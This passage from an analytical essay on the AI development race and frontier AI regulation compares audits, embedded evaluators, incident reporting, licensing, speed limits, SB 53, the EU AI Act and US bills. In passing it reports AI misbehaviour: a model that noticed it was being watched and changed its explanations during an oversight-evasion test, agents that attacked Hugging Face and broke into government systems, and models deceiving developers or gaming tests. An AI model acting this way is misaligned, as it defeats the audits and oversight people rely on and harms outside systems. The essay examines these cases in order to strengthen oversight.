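The table gives this factor for a careless developer with a 30% risk.

| Careful developer's risk | It wins a quarter of the time | It wins half the time | It wins three quarters of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
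| 10% | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 28% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

If care lowers the risk only from 30% to 28%, almost any acceleration cancels the benefit. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares should therefore think that founding a careful company is a mistake, even if its founders are as careful as they claim. Someone who agrees with Amodei can support founding one even if it makes the race considerably faster.

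The founders also have to judge themselves correctly. Suppose they think their risk is 10% when it is really 20%, and their entry multiplies both risks by 1.3. They expect to lower the average risk to 26% but instead raise it to 32.5%. Founders have an obvious reason to overrate their own care, as Tan's rivals do.

Influence over rivals can make the calculation much more favourable. If the newcomer's example reduces the careless developer's risk from 30% to 20%, the average falls to 15%, and the race would have to double both risks to cancel the gain. Even a newcomer that never wins does more good than harm if it persuades its rival to reduce the risk to 25% and makes the race less than 1.2 times as dangerous. Staying in second place would make sense if it caused much less acceleration than leading and kept most of the influence.

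All this assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If either system could cause one, the newcomer's risk adds to its rival's instead of partly replacing it. Independent risks of 30% and 10% combine to 37%, so the careful newcomer increases the danger even if nobody speeds up. To offset the risk it adds, it would have to reduce the careless developer's risk from 30% to about 22%. In that situation, the case for joining the race depends entirely on how much a careful company can reduce the others' risk, for instance through its example, its published methods or the defences it builds.

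### Should a careful developer leave the race?

A company that should not have entered the race might still be right to stay in it, because the methods it has published and the investors it has attracted would remain if it closed. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, estimates that removing any one company would slow AI down by less than 10%. That would delay a dangerous capability five years away by less than six months.

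Even this figure depends on the company keeping its staff and chips from other companies, which he considers implausible. He thinks it more likely that the staff would change jobs and cloud providers would find other customers. The leading project might then have more talent and computing power, and progress could speed up. Meanwhile, the most safety-conscious company would lose its influence with governments, and every other company would learn from its collapse not to listen to people who worry about AI.

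Alexander's 10% is a judgement, not a calculation. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, having fewer companies makes the race slower and safer. Both effects could be real, since the companies that remain after one leaves could go faster but would have less need to. But the model's result concerns the number of companies, and if a careful company left, the race would also lose that company's caution.

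Even a small slowdown can justify a careful developer leaving the race if care does little to reduce risk. In the invented example, a careful developer with a 10% risk raises the average from 20% to 30% by leaving, so the slowdown would have to cut the remaining developer's risk by a third to compensate. A delay of under six months seems unlikely to do that. If the careful developer's risk is 28%, leaving raises the average only from 29% to 30%, and a cut of about 3% would be enough. People who accept Alexander's estimate could therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic should close, because they disagree about alignment.

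Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Coxon rejects the idea that competitors' behaviour justifies joining the race, and thinks private companies should not be making this decision alone.

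Coxon had little to gain financially. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he still owned part of OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it would have to, because a company under pressure to race cuts corners or skips steps in its oversight. He thought the staff's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pressing on.

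Ian Krietzberg of Puck News complained to Fortune (2026) that Coxon had revealed no hidden information and no specific wrongdoing. That would seriously weaken an accusation of misconduct, but Coxon is arguing about how a race affects careful people, which he can do without revealing secrets. The lack of examples does weaken his prediction, as does Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model, though one delay of a few weeks barely tests what the company would do if it were losing.

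Coxon's career also shows a problem with using recruitment to raise standards. A company known for its caution can attract worried people and then use most of their talent to make AI more capable. Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He worked there on pretraining, which gives models their basic abilities, and switched to safety research only a week before he resigned.

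Others who share his fears have stayed. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, replied to Coxon's statement in a personal capacity, writing that developers have no reliable way to align their systems. He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Leike took a middle course, leaving a company he thought neglected safety for one he trusted more.

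The two camps' goals are closer than their choices suggest. Coxon called for coordination among developers and suggested that it might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Alexander opposes stopping alone, but he wants each company to declare that it would slow down if all its competitors did, to lobby governments and the public for such a slowdown, and to work out in advance how it would work.

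He also wants companies to take "merge-and-assist" clauses seriously. These are promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to success and start helping it. OpenAI made one in its 2018 charter. Such a promise would distinguish a developer that wants careful people to come first from one that just wants to come first, but only if the developer would admit that a rival was careful enough.

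Staying in the race is therefore easiest to defend if a company uses its position to change the rules for everyone. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the leading companies wasted that chance. He told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026) that the race was their own fault and might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. By autumn 2026, several of them were asking for a slower pace. Alexander had warned in July that a coordinated slowdown would take a long time to arrange. He added that there will always be a case for waiting another year, because next year's AI will be better at helping with alignment research.

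## Which rules would make careful research the norm?

A law can bind every developer, including those that would not follow a careful company's example. If all of them have to run the same tests and wait the same amount of time, being careful no longer puts a developer behind.

Different rules prevent different failures. A waiting period restrains a company in a hurry, but hardly affects a leader who wants to abuse the finished system. The table gives rough judgements of how much eight common proposals could help with each problem if a government enforced them.

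| Rule | Harmful aims | Carelessness | Competitive pressure | Spread to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Little | Some | Little | Some |
| Independent audits | Little | Much | Some | Some |
| Embedded evaluators | Some | Much | Some | Some |
| Incident reporting | Little | Much | Little | Some |
| Whistleblower protection | Much | Some | Some | Little |
| Liability | Little | Some | Some | Some |
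| Licensing | Little | Some | Much | Much |
| Speed limits | Little | Some | Much | Little |

### Who checks the developer's claims?

A risk assessment requires a developer to record what its model might do, how it tested for this and which safeguards it relies on. Careless teams benefit most, because it can reveal a danger they hadn't considered. Amodei wants developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That would cover the stage when the accidents of 2026 happened. But a developer could comply by writing a long document that never affects its decisions, especially if it sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

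An independent audit is harder to pass with paperwork alone, provided the auditor really is independent. Safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Those assessors have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again.

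An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and someone rechecks their work. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar system for AI, in which an independent body would accredit evaluators and arrange their funding.

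No instrument can measure alignment the way one can measure smoke. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that when OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could evade oversight, the model began to detect that it was being watched and changed its explanations to suit the study. A dangerous model that did the same could pass even an honest audit.

### Evaluators inside the company

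An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of them. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them. Evaluators on site might notice a faulty test while it is running, and they could tell rivals whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace.

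A company could also admit evaluators but move sensitive projects to teams they do not visit, or accept their reports and change nothing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that pay is a problem. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn as much, their salaries will come from people with a large stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for a job there. He expects something like the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

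Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors work alongside the staff of large banks. Karpf replies that the supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. The record of bank supervision gives both some support. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared American banks that supervisors watched more closely, because they were among the largest in their district, with similar banks that received less attention. The closely watched banks made safer loans and suffered less in downturns, and they grew as fast and were as profitable as the others.

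Access does little good, however, unless supervisors have the power and will to act on warnings. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had been slow to see how serious the problems were and to make the bank fix them.

Bank examiners have also learned from a long history of failures how to recognize an unsound loan, while AI evaluators have no comparable experience. Regulators can close a bank over a weekend and protect its depositors, but they could not shut down an escaped model and protect the public in the same way.

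### Learning about accidents and misconduct

Aviation offers a better precedent for learning from small accidents. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

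Nobody can say how many crashes these reports prevented. A joint team of airlines, manufacturers and officials used accident and incident data to choose safety improvements, and it reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% in the decade from 1998. Better equipment contributed to the drop.

AI developers could learn from each other too. Anthropic began reviewing its old transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But pilots usually know at once when they have nearly hit a mountain, while AI developers have taken weeks or months to notice what their agents did. If companies must report only the incidents they know about, they have a reason not to look for others, so a duty to report works best alongside a duty to monitor.

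Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing staff who report a danger. Of these rules, it is the strongest defence against a leader with harmful aims, because such a leader can mislead an auditor more easily than they can mislead the engineers carrying out the plan. But a company could set up the confidential reporting line the law requires and still let so few people see a sensitive project that nobody is likely to use the line.

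### Liability, licences and speed limits

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. But liability works poorly for catastrophes, because no company can pay for one. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is at most $20 billion. Liability might also lead a developer to keep fewer written records of the risks it knows about. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, so that a company could still be sued even if it obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

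Licensing requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. This relieves competitive pressure, because nobody can release first by skipping the tests, and it lets a government stop dangerous weights from becoming public. But the regulator has to be able to judge models for itself. In June Amodei cited the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft in the United States, as an example for AI regulation to follow. The agency let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX and did not fully understand one of the aircraft's new control systems. Two 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI developer could also tune a model to pass the required tests. If the licence covered only release, the developer could keep using a model internally after it failed the tests.

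Amodei proposes a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The rule would slow development more as AI got better at research. If a company needs six months to build each generation, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to nine months and cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortens the building time to one month, the same wait cuts the pace by three quarters, from 12 generations a year to three.

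If a company needed each model to make the next, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year, however fast it could build them. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would allow up to 26. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that 14 days is shorter than the period Amodei wants in law.

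A developer could technically comply with such a rule by improving its models in small steps, so that none counted as "much more capable" than the last, or by relabeling some of its research as safety work. It could also let the 90 days pass without studying the model, so the rule would also need to require tests.

### What is law, what is voluntary and what is only proposed

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main content | Could the government stop a model? |
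|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the most capable models | Yes, within the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | No |
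| White House accord | Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor, a board committee | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Safety plans, incident reports, reviews by private verifiers | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government standards and evaluators, liability, limits on capability growth | Yes |
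| Amodei's five principles | Outline for a law | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit, pacing | Yes |

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They can change the framework, and even weaken it, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of models that only their own staff use. The law's whistleblower provisions cover employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks. Other staff rely on California's general protections, which mainly cover reports of illegal acts and so may not cover someone who reports a dangerous but legal plan.

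Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. It covers a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if someone is killed or hurt. It covers other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, if this is done in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report a similar attack in California only if it involved this kind of deception.

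The EU AI Act has stronger penalties than California's law. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which was about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and much of what went wrong in 2026 happened during tests.

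How officials apply these laws will matter as much as the wording. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, but the federal government can already stop a release. It used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing frontier models, played only a small part in these decisions, and no one is legally required to follow its advice. A presidential order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of new models. The framework for that review was still unpublished in September, when a coalition of advocates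 asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), so developers could hardly plan their safety work around it.

### What the White House accord adds

The accord asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent the models from breaking into other systems. On 3 December the six signatories agreed to form an internal checking team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

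These dates make the accord more concrete, but a company could still meet them all with little effort. The accord does not specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Companies do not have to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but did not sign.

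The most important part of the accord may be a promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. Amodei had said that companies might need a waiver from antitrust law to discuss slowing down together. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests the promise might act as such a waiver in practice, and notes that the accord's terms could still be made law.

### What Congress is considering

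An early version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That version would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the MONITOR and SAFE proposals.

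Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider SAFE the strongest of the three. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to check developers, whereas SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal use and release. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

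SAFE is also the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. Its outline came out on 19 November and its draft text on 2 December. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

Amodei's five principles overlap heavily with SAFE. The fifth, pacing, would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power and would have a qualified agency such as CAISI set the thresholds. His outline gives no threshold values, so it could describe a strict law or a very lenient one. Anthropic's own steps towards the principles are experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI.

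Some politicians think these proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently, and Casar responded to Amodei's outline by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban suits those who, like MIRI, think alignment is out of reach. The other proposals assume that careful developers can make powerful systems safe if they have enough time.

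### Would the leading companies write the rules?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, is less hostile to safety rules. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the AI companies' worries are genuine, but that cheaper open-weight models also threaten their business. He said governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

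Anthropic's lobbying gives this objection some support. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the company has been promoting a draft bill that would let a developer pay its own evaluators, as long as the payment did not affect their independence. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this condition is hard to meet. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. That threshold is high, but it closely resembles the one in SB 53.

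One reply is to regulate only the large companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the law to these companies instead of to particular models or uses, much as American law does in insurance and finance. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue for developers that have trained a frontier model, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). That threshold would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI but exempt almost every startup.

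A revenue threshold largely resolves the complaint about paperwork, but it would miss a startup with billions from investors and almost no sales. It also doesn't address von Thun's worry about rules that would benefit the leading companies regardless of compliance costs, such as a ban on publishing weights. He wants public authorities to decide what counts as safe, and competition law to stop AI companies from locking customers in. I think the risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to keep developers from choosing their evaluators or setting the thresholds, but not to abandon rules altogether, because the same companies would then set the standards among themselves, as the accord encourages.

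Karpf objects to letting the companies set the pace at all. He believes Amodei is sincere but expects him to revise his proposals whenever they hinder Anthropic, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Amodei has since moved closer to Karpf's position. In his November essay, he accepts that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that broke its promises could endanger everyone, and he asks for compulsory rules.

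Governments need people who can evaluate frontier systems, but Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that most of them work for the companies that build those systems. Britain shows that a state can recruit enough of them to be useful. Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, CAISI, according to Transformer. The safety reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found, and none that CAISI found.

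### Does regulation concentrate power?

Strict rules could reduce the number of developers, because some will fail the tests or be unable to afford compliance. That may slow a race, but it leaves the remaining developers with more power and fewer rivals to hold them in check. Licensing also lets officials decide which companies can sell a very valuable technology.

American officials have already given reasons to worry about how they would use it. In April 2026 the White House, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, removed the new head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer reports that the decision to block Mythos and Fable came about as advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to influence the president.

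Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to block a model to four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic's draft bill would also make the Commerce Department convince a federal judge that a block is justified. These limits would make it harder to punish a company for its politics, though a court case may take too long if a model is about to escape. Leaving states free to pass stricter laws would keep one administration from deciding everything.

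### Developers abroad and models already downloaded

A country's laws can reach a foreign developer only if the developer wants something from that country, such as customers, chips or cloud computing. The EU AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Amodei wants the United States to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres, so that American companies can take more care without losing their lead. But Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's AI task force, argued that slowing down at home would not stop other countries from advancing, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

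No law can recall weights people have already downloaded, or the many altered versions on Hugging Face that no longer refuse dangerous requests. A government can only act before the next release, so delay matters. If SAFE passed today and open-weight models kept trailing the best closed ones by four to seven months, open-weight models would match today's best models about a year before most of SAFE's measures began. Rules for developers therefore cannot replace defences that work whatever model an attacker uses, such as screening DNA orders.

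### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on very little. In November 2023 both signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier AI. A year later their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) found the two countries moving further apart. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Global Times accused Amodei in September of wanting to exclude China from global AI governance through "regulatory monopolies".

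The same month, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, OpenAI's agents got into computer systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments, according to Tom's Hardware. If American AI agents got into Chinese military systems, Chinese officials might mistake the accident for an attack unless someone in Washington could quickly explain it.

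The explanation would help only if the developer had noticed the accident, and if someone in Beijing answered and believed it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline also would not slow either country down. An agreement on speed would require each to check what the other was training, which is a much bigger concession than reporting accidents to each other.
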